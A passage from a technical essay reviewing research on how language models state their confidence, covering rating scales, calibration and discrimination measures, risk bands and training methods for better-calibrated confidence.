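Every model had its best ratio on the 0–20 scale and its worst on 0–5. The advantage of 0–20 over 0–100 was fairly small. Averaged over seven models in the later version, the ratio was 0.82 on 0–20 (95% interval 0.78 to 0.86) and 0.76 on 0–100 (0.72 to 0.80). For GPT-5.2, the advantage remained when Dai made the model's output more random, asked it to act as a calibrated forecaster, or reversed the scale so that 0 meant certainty.

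Dai also raised the bottom of the scale while keeping the top at 100. Starting at 20 made little difference. When the scale started at 60, the models kept giving numbers near the top, and the ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.78 to 0.55 for Qwen3-235B.

Ratings still clustered on round numbers when the scale had an unusual range. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's ratings were multiples of five, although only a fifth of the available numbers are. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share was still 58%, and 9% of its ratings were clearly outside the permitted range. For Gemini, 18% were outside the range and the ratio fell to 0.50. A developer who uses an unusual scale to make a model think harder about its confidence will probably get worse ratings.

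### Why six values did worse than 101

The poor results on the 0–5 scale seem to conflict with the clustering. Dai used entropy to measure how evenly the models spread their ratings across the available values. On the 0–100 scale, entropy was between 0.95 and 1.88 bits, which is roughly what a model would score if it used two values (1 bit) to four values (2 bits) equally often. The six values on the 0–5 scale should therefore be enough.

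The placement of the six values probably explains part of this. The models most often gave 90, 95 and 100, but a 0–5 scale has nothing between 4 (80%) and 5 (100%). A model that would have given 90, 95 and 100 for three different answers has to give at least two of them the same rating. The four values below 4 cover levels of confidence that the models rarely express.

The 0–100 scale may also hide distinctions that a model can make. On the 0–20 scale, the entropy of the ratings on MMLU questions was 2.85 bits for GPT-5.2 and 3.02 bits for LLaMA-4-Maverick, equivalent to using seven or eight values equally often. A scale with six values can't exceed 2.58 bits. But much of the extra variety may have been noise, because GPT-5.2's entropy nearly doubled from the 0–100 scale to the 0–20 scale, while its efficiency ratio on the same questions rose only from 0.94 to 0.97.

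The way Dai calculated meta-d′ may also have put the short scale at a disadvantage. The standard method fits a model to all the confidence levels at once. Dai instead divided the ratings into "high" and "low" at a single cut-off, either 0.9 or 0.95 of the way up the scale. (Dai promises results for both cut-offs but gives only one set of figures.) On a 0–5 scale, only a 5 is above either cut-off, so every rating from 0 to 4 counts equally as "low".

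The same problem affects the scales with a raised bottom. A rating of 95 is above the 0.9 cut-off on the 0–100 scale, but it is only 0.875 of the way up the 60–100 scale, so it counts as low confidence there. If GPT-5.2 kept giving 95, its most common rating would switch from high to low confidence. Failing to adapt to the new scale is a fault, but it doesn't mean the model has become worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

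Expected calibration error (ECE), which doesn't use this cut-off, was also worst on the 0–5 scale, where it was 0.01 to 0.02 higher than on 0–100. That difference is smaller than the effect of how Dai grouped the ratings. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU with the 0–100 scale, ECE was 0.082 with groups of equal width and 0.051 with groups containing equal numbers of ratings. With the second grouping, ECE on the 0–20 scale was 0.048, so its advantage over 0–100 almost disappears.

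AUROC would be a better test, because it uses every level of confidence. Dai gives it only for the 0–100 scale, and Gemini's value of 0.79 doesn't fit the other results. If Gemini rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those, then it gave that rating to about 69% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones. Even if its other ratings had separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, its AUROC would have been only about 0.57.

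The standard efficiency ratio also requires questions with two possible answers, but MMLU questions have four and GSM8K answers can be any number. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, warns against applying the ratio to other kinds of question. In an earlier version of the paper, Cacioli had calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from one table of correctness and confidence, which pushes their ratio towards 1 regardless of how well the model judges itself. Cacioli has since replaced the ratio with a different measure. Dai's ratios aren't all close to 1, so Dai may have calculated d′ in another way. But dividing Dai's meta-d′ by the ratio gives an average d′ for LLaMA-4-Maverick of 1.81 on the 0–5 scale and 2.01 on the 0–100 scale. The confidence scale shouldn't affect d′, which measures the ability to answer questions, and the model answered 76% correctly in both conditions.

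The clustering is therefore much better established than the ranking of the scales. It is based on simple counts, and the study of recommenders found the same narrow range. Finding out whether 0–20 is the best scale, or 0–5 the worst, would require a new analysis with a measure that treats the scales equally. Dai also didn't test a scale with three values, or one that describes each value in words.

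The best scale length may also depend on the task. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models grading other work agreed most closely with human graders on a 0–5 scale. This is a reason not to use 0–20 for everything, though it doesn't directly contradict Dai, because agreeing with people about an essay's quality is different from knowing whether one's own answer is right.

### Asking for a band or grouping a number afterwards

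A developer who wants three bands can ask the model for low, medium or high, or ask for a number and sort it into a band later. Dai's results don't show which is better, because a model may rate itself differently on a 0–5 scale than on a 0–100 scale. One way to find out would be to round the 0–100 ratings to six values and compare them with the ratings from the 0–5 prompt.

Grouping the model's numbers into bands afterwards keeps the original numbers, so the developer can move the boundaries once there are results to check them against. The developer can also move them if the consequences of a mistake change. For example, a company that decides to review every answer with less than a 90% chance of being right can find those answers using calibrated numbers, but not if the model was told to put everything above 70% in one band.

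Rounding probabilities into broad categories loses information when the probabilities are informative. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts by people into broad categories, including ones that match the expressions recommended to intelligence analysts. The forecasts consistently became less accurate, and the loss was not limited to extreme probabilities or questions about the near future.

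Bands lose less precision when a model rarely gives ratings other than 90, 95 and 100, but badly placed boundaries can put all of those ratings in the same band. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings on the 0–100 scale covered only about 12 points. If a developer divided the scale at 30 and 70, nearly every answer would be "high". Boundaries between 90 and 95 and between 95 and 100 would preserve more of the differences between ratings, but "low" would then include answers rated at 90% confidence. The developer would have to test what each band means and tell users.

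Sometimes no boundary between bands separates true answers from false ones well. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, asked Qwen3-8B whether its answers to trivia questions were correct and used the probability it assigned to "Yes" as its confidence. So many scores were close to the maximum that any threshold that accepted a reasonable share of the true answers also accepted 24% of the false ones. The scores were continuous probabilities, so a preference for round numbers can't have caused this clustering.

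One remedy is to ask the model about rival answers too. A model with little information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Both claims can't be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. The method divides each score by the 120% total, which gives 50%. It also checks how often the model produces the same answer when asked repeatedly. Together, these steps spread the scores out and improve calibration, but they require more questions per answer.

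Asking the model directly for a band is simpler, but the model then decides where the boundaries lie. Two answers labelled "medium" may be near opposite ends of the band, and nobody can separate them later.

A compromise is to ask for a probability for every band. One output might have a 5% chance of being low risk, 90% medium and 5% high, while another has 10%, 50% and 40%. Both are most likely to be medium, but the second deserves more attention. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) supports keeping these probabilities, rather than only the most likely category, when models label data for researchers, because doing so improves the later statistical analysis.

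*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) describes earlier work by Licht and colleagues, who averaged a model's possible scores, weighting each by its probability. This partly corrected the clustering of scores on a few values. The correction was weaker for larger models, because they put so much probability on one score that the average barely differed from it.

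### What the labels mean to a model

Even when each band has a short definition, a model may not use them all. Hong and colleagues, who work for a company that sells text analysis, had GPT-4.1 read comments about a game from about 10,000 baseball fans and predict the 0-to-10 rating each fan had given. The model also labelled its confidence as high (an explicit rating or clear sentiment), medium (mixed or limited cues) or low (ambiguous text).

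GPT-4.1 predicted the exact rating 50% of the time when it said "high" and 16% of the time when it said "medium". It never said "low". The overall rate of exact matches was 36%, so it must have labelled roughly 60% of its predictions high and 40% medium. The labels were informative, but the three-band scale had become a two-band scale. (The model could also decline to make a prediction, which it did for 20 to 25 responses in each run, and those may have been the ones for which "low" was intended.)

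The misses don't make the "high" label overconfident, because its definition described the evidence in the text and didn't specify a success rate. For example, a fan can write with obvious enthusiasm without making clear whether the rating was 9 or 10.

Direct tests of low, medium and high labels on 2026 models are scarce. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It had seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, classify descriptions of biological experiments and label their own confidence. The task isn't well suited to testing the labels, because Claude agreed with the reference classification on 96% of a set of 1,097 experiments, which leaves only about 40 disagreements for its confidence to predict. Some of those were probably errors in the reference, since two databases disagreed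 with each other on 24 of the 236 experiments they had both classified. No published experiment seems to compare undefined bands with carefully defined ones on the strongest current models.

Research on probability words gives some idea of what to expect from undefined labels. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) had 19 models turn numbers from 0 to 100 into words and then turn the words back. Four models, including GPT-5.4 nano, did no better than always answering 50, which would be wrong by 25 points on average. Several of the most advanced models were very consistent for most words but varied more on "possible", which people also interpret in different ways.

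A model might still use such words consistently, even if people would use them differently. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* To estimate how sure a model was of a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If 2 out of 10 did, they put the model's internal confidence at 80%. They then defined the meaning of "I think" for that model as its average internal confidence in the sentences where it used the phrase.

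These meanings were fairly stable within a dataset but less so between datasets. For GPT-5, a phrase's meaning in one part of a dataset predicted the model's internal confidence in the rest with an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.26 on a different dataset. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases barely differed in meaning. The standard deviation of their meanings within a dataset was about 8% of the average, so a user would learn little from whether it said "probably" or "perhaps".

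Models were better at keeping the phrases in the same order, although much of this consistency came from sentences without any hedge. When Liu and Cohan excluded those sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Still, the phrases of larger models tended to form several distinct groups by internal confidence. This suggests using a few bands rather than a long list of hedges, since a model that can't reliably distinguish "likely" from "probably" may still separate two or three broad levels.

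Anchoring the bands to probabilities gives evaluators a definite claim to test. Probabilities can be hard to establish for actions, however, so examples may be more useful there. A developer could specify that reading a public file is low risk, installing a new package is medium, and deleting a database is high. The examples have to include some borderline cases, because interpretations of "medium" will differ on those.

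A model may not follow a definition even when it is clear. Hong and colleagues cite research by Halterman and Keith, who found that a model may use the meaning it learned in training instead of a definition that differs from it. Someone who defines "high risk" as any action with more than a 5% chance of causing damage should check whether the model labels a 10% chance as high, since most people wouldn't.

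The same anchored wording can also affect models differently. In the study of recommenders, one such prompt raised a Llama model's average confidence from 75 to 86 on recommendations from Yelp, a review site. It lowered a Claude model's average from 67 to 53, although 91% of Claude's recommendations were in the catalogue. The prompt changed the recommendations as well as the ratings, so this isn't a clean test of how the wording affects ratings. Still, a developer who switches to another model can't assume the old definitions will produce the same bands.

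### Bands that combine likelihood and severity

Risk labels are harder to define than confidence labels because they have to cover both likelihood and severity. OpenHands' definitions mention only the impact of an action, so they give the model no rule for rating an action with a small chance of serious damage. Some organisations instead use a risk matrix, a table with bands of likelihood along one side, bands of severity along the other, and an overall rating in each cell.

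In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that a risk matrix can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

Suppose a mistake by an agent can cost up to $10,000. A company divides both likelihood and cost into three equal bands, numbers them 1 to 3, and multiplies the two numbers to get a risk score. An action with a 35% chance of causing $3,500 of damage is in the middle band for both, so it scores 4. An action with a 30% chance of causing $10,000 of damage is in the bottom band for likelihood and the top band for cost, so it scores 3. The expected cost is $1,225 for the first action and $3,000 for the second, but the scores rank the first as more dangerous.

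Cox also found that a matrix can be worse than random when the likelier harms are milder. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75. A simple matrix rates a harm high if both numbers are above 0.5, low if both are below 0.5, and medium otherwise. A harm with a likelihood and severity of 0.375 each is rated low, though its expected severity is 0.375 × 0.375, or about 0.14. A harm with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is rated medium, though its expected severity is only 0.065. Every harm in the low band has a higher expected severity than every harm in the medium band, so dealing with the medium ones first is worse than choosing at random. An AI agent's mistakes may well follow a similar pattern, with many small errors and rare disasters.

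A model could judge likelihood and severity correctly, apply a risk matrix as instructed, and still rank two actions in the wrong order. Retraining the model wouldn't help, because the matrix causes the error.

Asking for likelihood and severity separately avoids this. The developer can then multiply a probability by an estimated cost, or use the overlapping severity levels that Taggart and Wilke propose for weather warnings. Separate ratings also make errors easier to diagnose. If a model rates the deletion of a customer database as low risk, the two ratings show whether it rated the deletion as unlikely or failed to account for the lack of a backup.

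## Judging the model's own answers

Even a well-designed scale is only useful if the model has some information about whether its answer is right. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, so one source of information is the probability it gave to the words of its answer. Another is how consistent its answers are. A model that gives the same answer in ten runs is more likely to be right than one that gives six different answers, but checking this requires running it repeatedly. The model's internal state, meaning the numbers it computes while reading and writing, can also differ between right and wrong answers. But a rating may only copy common phrasing. People probably write "I'm 90% sure" much more often than "I'm 35% sure", and a model trained on their text may repeat the more common phrase whatever its answer is.

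### P(True) and P(I know)

Early research at Anthropic mostly looked at the probabilities behind models' words rather than at what the models wrote about their confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability a model gave to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated, so options with a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

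Open questions have no lettered options to compare, so the researchers had the model answer first, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True". They tested this on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, maths word problems and programming. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, and larger models did better, even though models tended to find their own answers more plausible than they should. Worked examples in the prompt mainly improved calibration and had little effect on AUROC. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question improved its judgement more generally.

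P(I know), or P(IK), is the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly. The researchers sampled answers to many questions, checked them, and trained an extra output on the model to predict success from the question alone. P(IK) rose, as it should, when the prompt included a relevant document or a useful hint.

After training on trivia only, P(IK) could still help predict which maths, story and code questions the model would get right, but its values no longer matched the model's success rates. A threshold chosen on trivia would therefore accept too many or too few code answers.

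Kadavath and colleagues also questioned what P(IK) measures, since the model may have learned which questions are hard for anyone rather than which ones it can answer itself. To test this, they compared two models of about equal ability that had been trained on different text. Each model predicted its own success slightly better than the other's.

### Saturation near the top

Researchers extract P(True) and P(IK) from a model as numbers, but a user who asks for a confidence rating gets text, which usually contains less information. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models of that time mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and suggested that the models were imitating how people talk. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show the same pattern more recently, with ratings that cluster on 90, 95 and 100.

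Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared several sources of information in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The model answered 1,000 trivia questions and got 57% right, but gave close to the maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions.

| What predicts whether the answer is right | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The confidence the model states | 0.55 |
| How spread out the probabilities for its first token are | 0.70 |
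| A probe of its internal state at the end of the answer | 0.81 |
| How many of ten attempts are correct | 0.999 |

A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's internal numbers, in this case to predict whether an answer is right. This probe used the network's last layer, and another that used the middle layer reached 0.84. The model's internal state therefore contained a good deal of information about whether its answers were right that its stated confidence did not reflect.

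The last row is less impressive than it looks because its measure already uses the correct answers. Cacioli calls it self-consistency, but it counts the attempts that match the answer key. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent, yet it scores 0 out of 10. When the correct answer is unknown, only agreement between attempts is available, and that would do worse.

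Larger models seem to rate their own answers more reliably. Servajean and Servajean reported efficiency ratios of about 0.65 to 0.90 for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. These models' ratings could still improve, but they were much better than the near-useless ratings of the small Gemma model.

Researchers call ratings saturated when they pile up near the top of the scale. Wang and Stengel-Eskin think suggestibility is part of the cause. When a model has little information about a topic, they suggest, its confidence in a claim rises just because the claim is in the prompt. To test this, they had Qwen3-8B generate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and rate each candidate separately. After adjusting for candidates that meant the same thing, the ratings for each question should total at most 100%, and the total should be close to zero when the model had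 no good answer, if it could detect that. On average, the totals were higher for the questions it got wrong than for those it got right. Some totals for the wrong answers were near zero, so the model did sometimes detect that none of its candidates was right, but many were far above 100%.

As in the earlier example of the actor's birth year, the researchers correct an answer's rating by dividing it by the total for that answer and its rivals, if the total is above 100%. They then average the result with the agreement between repeated answers. The two parts contribute different information, since Qwen3-8B's most likely answer was also its highest-rated one on only 592 of the 1,000 questions. Across several models, the combined method lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.077 on the trivia questions and 0.092 on harder factual questions, compared with the best alternative.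 It also did better with 10 calls to the model than measuring agreement alone did with 100. Discrimination improved too, because the method can rank answers that had all received the maximum rating.

### Where a stated rating comes from

Cacioli describes the poor ratings of small models as a "readout failure", in which the information exists but doesn't reach the text. The main evidence for this is three studies of models' internal workings, which support it to different degrees.

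Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied when a model arrives at its confidence in an answer. They had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then pick a confidence category such as "almost certain". The first token after the answer is a line break, which the model processes before it reads the request for a rating. The researchers copied the model's internal state at the line break from a question where it was unsure into one where it was confident. Its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. When they prevented the model from looking back at the question and answer while it chose a rating, only about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control test. The model had apparently evaluated the answer already and was retrieving the result.

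That evaluation was more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures of the probability the model assigned to its answer explained only 10% of the variation in its stated confidence, while its internal state after the answer explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a richer kind of self-evaluation, but the stated categories predicted right answers less well than average token probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). The researchers found broadly the same mechanism in Qwen 2.5 7B and in a reasoning model, Magistral Small.

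In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted one probe to predict how often a model would get a question right, and a second to predict the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate. But the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns in the model's internal state, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 means perpendicular directions and 1 means identical ones). When stating its confidence, the model therefore seemed to make little use of the information that best predicted its success.

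The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Miao and Ungar's prompt told the model not to solve the problem, so its rating was a forecast. Gemma rated an answer it had already given. Gemma was also about four times as large as Miao and Ungar's model.

Miao and Ungar report that the two patterns became strongly opposed (−0.63) when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. They think reasoning contaminates the rating. But the prompt asked for the rating first, so the model had written no reasoning when it gave the number. A simpler explanation may be that the new prompt changed how the model interpreted the request.

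They also used the first probe to correct the models' stated confidence. For each maths problem, they adjusted the model's internal state until its stated confidence was close to the probe's estimate. ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral-7B and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B. This shows that useful information can be extracted from the models. But the corrected number is hardly the model's own assessment, because it comes from a probe that the researchers fitted using known results.

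A third explanation is that part of the network pushes ratings up. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied questions that two 3-billion-parameter models had answered wrongly but confidently. They replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one and focused on cases where this made the model less confident. Comparing the two versions, they traced the inflated ratings to a small set of components in the middle and later layers. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones.

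Zhao and colleagues report that suppressing the ten most important components lowered Llama-3.2-3B's ECE from 0.57 to 0.02 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161 on one set of factual questions. The constant "20%" label in the earlier example had almost the same Brier score, so the gain could come almost entirely from lower ratings overall rather than from the model becoming better at recognising its mistakes.

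Outside researchers can't inspect the internal states of the strongest current models, so it isn't known how much of this applies to them. The problem also affects models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that users often take such reasoning as a sign of competence. It also found that distillation, which trains one model on another's output, can change a model's internal confidence without changing how decisive it sounds.

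### Letting the model delegate

A model's self-rating can be poor because the model lacks self-knowledge or because it is bad at expressing that knowledge in numbers. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested models' behavior instead of asking them to rate themselves.

Each model first took a test on its own to establish which questions it could answer. It then played a game in which it saw questions from the test again and could either answer each one or pass it to a teammate. The aim was for the team to get as many right as possible. The prompt contained the results of an earlier round, so the model could estimate how good its teammate was. A model with perfect self-knowledge and an average teammate would pass the teammate exactly the questions it would get wrong itself.

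Ackerman used 447 difficult science questions and 500 short factual ones, each set in both multiple-choice and open form. The models included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 without extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. A model could do fairly well by passing on questions that look hard to anyone, so Ackerman controlled for each question's topic, length, answer type and, where available, human difficulty ratings. For some models, the controls also included the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

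Many models were still more likely to choose to answer questions they had got right on the first test, but the relationship was weak. The highest partial correlation for any model on any set of questions was 0.3, which corresponds to 9% of the variation in its decisions. Few models showed this pattern on all four sets. Newer models generally did better, so models released since the study may do better still.

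Correctness is a harsh standard for judging these decisions about whether to delegate, because a model can be sure of a wrong answer. Ackerman also compared the decisions with how evenly each model had spread its probability across the options on the first test. The correlation reached almost 0.5 for the best model. Models apparently use some internal sign of uncertainty, or something closely related to it, when they decide whether to delegate.

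Some models hardly ever delegated, even when the teammate had answered everything correctly. Ackerman suspects this reluctance comes from the later stages of training and may explain GPT-5's weak results. A developer who wants an agent to hand over hard cases should test whether it does so, since good ratings wouldn't guarantee it.

A second game tested whether models could anticipate their own answers. The model saw a question it had already answered, without its answer, and a message told it, sometimes falsely, that the answer was wrong and that it should choose another. To choose a different answer reliably, it had to work out what it would have said. Ackerman compared how often the model changed its answer after this message with how often it did so after being told that its first response had been lost in transmission. The effect was again modest and had simpler explanations for several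 models, but none of the alternatives Ackerman tested could explain the GPT models' results. Models that did well at this game did not always do well at delegating, so knowing whether one has an answer and knowing what that answer is may be separate abilities.

### Training on target numbers

Training can make a model's stated confidence more useful, but a lower expected calibration error (ECE) is not enough to show this, because a developer can correct calibration without training. Better discrimination is more valuable than better calibration, since it means the model's confidence more reliably separates its correct answers from its wrong ones.

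The most direct method is to train the model on examples that include the right confidence. Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, followed by the target. Cacioli had pre-registered the experiment, publishing the method and the criteria for success in advance.

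The plan failed, with AUROC on new questions falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy falling by 7.6 percentage points. The plan had included only questions where the model's most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, most of them with a target of 95%. The model always stated 95%, which was enough to match nearly all of its targets.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. (Cacioli's estimate of the gain is 0.17, which doesn't match the 0.22 difference between the scores.) The new model used only two ratings. It was right on 77% of the answers it rated 95%, and on 22% of those it rated 5%. In effect, it had learned to sort answers into two bands but gave them inaccurate percentages, which a developer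 could correct by relabelling the bands.

The model's accuracy fell from 57% to 50%, possibly because it had trained on 893 wrong answers. The improvement in its ratings transferred only partly to the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, where AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.62. Reported accuracy on MMLU rose from 54% to 77%, which is hard to believe after training on trivia. The trained model wrote its answers in a different format, and Cacioli had to extract them by a different method. The successful version was also an unplanned experiment on one small model, so it needs repeating.

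### ConfTuner's loss

ConfTuner doesn't need a target for each question. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the Brier score to the probabilities that a model gives to different confidence ratings. The model answers a question and writes "Confidence:". Before it writes a number, the method reads the probability qᵢ of each possible rating i from 0 to 100, and then calculates the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

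loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of writing "90" and a 20% chance of writing "50". If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.70. If it is right, the loss is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.06. Training changes the model so that ratings with a large loss become less likely.

Over many similar questions, the loss is smallest when the model always writes the number closest to its real chance of being right. If it answers two thirds of such questions correctly, the best rating is 67. The method needs only one answer per question, checked for correctness, and 2,000 questions were enough.

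Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several steps of reasoning. They then tested the models on four other datasets, which cover maths, trivia, common misconceptions, and questions that require unstated steps. They also asked the trained models to rate their confidence as high, medium or low, although the training had used only numbers. The table shows averages across the four test datasets before and after training.

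| Model | ECE | AUROC with numbers | AUROC with high, medium and low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 | 0.57 → 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 | 0.52 → 0.64 |

Discrimination improved on unfamiliar questions, and most of the gain carried over to the bands. The average AUROC of 0.61 to 0.64 is still low, and some individual results were worse. Ministral's bands scored exactly 0.50, no better than guessing, on the questions with unstated steps.

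Li and colleagues trained a Llama model to rate the answers of GPT-4o, a much stronger model. The Llama model's ratings had a higher average AUROC than GPT-4o's own (0.63 versus 0.59) and a lower ECE. The Llama model had no access to GPT-4o's internal state, so it had probably learned to recognise difficult questions and implausible answers. Some of the improvement in models trained to rate themselves may have the same source, which again raises Kadavath and colleagues' doubt about what such training teaches. That may not matter to a user who only wants to know which answers to check.

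### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning has a model produce many responses and then makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Many reasoning models train this way with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives them no reason to report doubt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) subtracts a Brier penalty for the stated confidence c:

reward = z − (c − z)²,

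where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the model's chance of being right is p, its best rating is c = p, which earns p² on average. Since p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer that is most likely to be right.

The choice of penalty matters because some rules that reward truthful probabilities can also reward deliberately wrong answers. With the logarithmic rule, the penalty for a stated confidence c is −ln(c) if the answer is right and −ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. A truthful model with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would score 0, which is higher, by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

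Wang and colleagues tested this kind of training on Qwen3-8B. They trained the model on maths problems, then evaluated it on eight maths benchmarks and eight benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, which the training had not covered. They also developed CalibSFT, an extra training stage before reinforcement learning.

| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
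|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| CalibSFT, then reward with the Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The Brier penalty improved both calibration and discrimination, but the gain in discrimination was much smaller on the general questions. Accuracy rose from 59% to 65% on maths and fell slightly on the rest. The benchmark results suggest that the method improves discrimination, at least on maths, although Wang and colleagues treat the flat AUROC they saw during training as evidence that it does not.

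One paper argues that a model's habits before reinforcement learning limit what it can learn. It calls the model's initial spread of confidence ratings the "confidence prior". Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B rated their confidence below 50% in less than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning only reinforces ratings that the model produces, and it adjusts each rating in proportion to how often the model produces it. If a model writes "95%" in half of its responses and "30%" in one of a thousand, even a large reward for "30%" has little effect. After training with the Brier penalty, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a difficult maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

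CalibSFT first trains the model to use the whole confidence scale. Qwen3-8B produces 50 responses to each question. The target confidence for a response is the average of the model's success rate on the question and that response's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the success rate is 0.6, so right responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. Because 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, Wang and colleagues draw equal numbers of responses for each target value.

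They also found a way to keep the wrong answers in the training data without teaching the model to give them. The model learns confidence ratings from all responses, but reasoning and answers only from the correct ones. This addresses both problems in Cacioli's experiment, where leaving out the wrong answers removed the low ratings and including them may have reduced accuracy. With CalibSFT alone, Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of its original level.

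CalibSFT alone also shows that calibration can improve while discrimination gets worse. On the general questions, it cut ECE almost in half, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The model had learned to be less confident on unfamiliar tasks but was worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Adding reinforcement learning raised AUROC to 0.71. Wang and colleagues also combined CalibSFT with four other reinforcement learning methods, and discrimination improved each time, though with one the gain on general questions was only 0.01.

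They also trained the model to state low, medium or high confidence. With CalibSFT and the Brier penalty, these ratings had an AUROC of 0.80 on maths and 0.68 on general questions, compared with 0.86 and 0.71 for probabilities with two decimal places. Without CalibSFT, the ratings were better calibrated than the probabilities on general questions, with an ECE of 0.24 against 0.33. With CalibSFT, the probabilities were slightly better calibrated, at 0.18 against 0.20.

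## Predicting which tasks the model can do

A coding agent that has written a patch can reread it and look for mistakes, such as a case it forgot. Before it starts, the agent has only the request and perhaps the existing files. To predict whether it will succeed, it has to judge how hard the task is, know what it can do with its tools, and anticipate its mistakes. On a long task, it also has to guess whether it would notice those mistakes in time to fix them.

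A reasoning model asked to forecast its chances on a short maths problem can easily solve the problem in its hidden reasoning and rate its answer instead. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) tries to prevent this with a prompt that tells gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that it fails the task if it starts solving the problem. The paper also had two other models forecast gpt-oss-120b's success, which helps to separate self-knowledge from a sense of how hard the problems are. It concludes that models can predict the risk of failure.

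### Checking a forecast against repeated attempts

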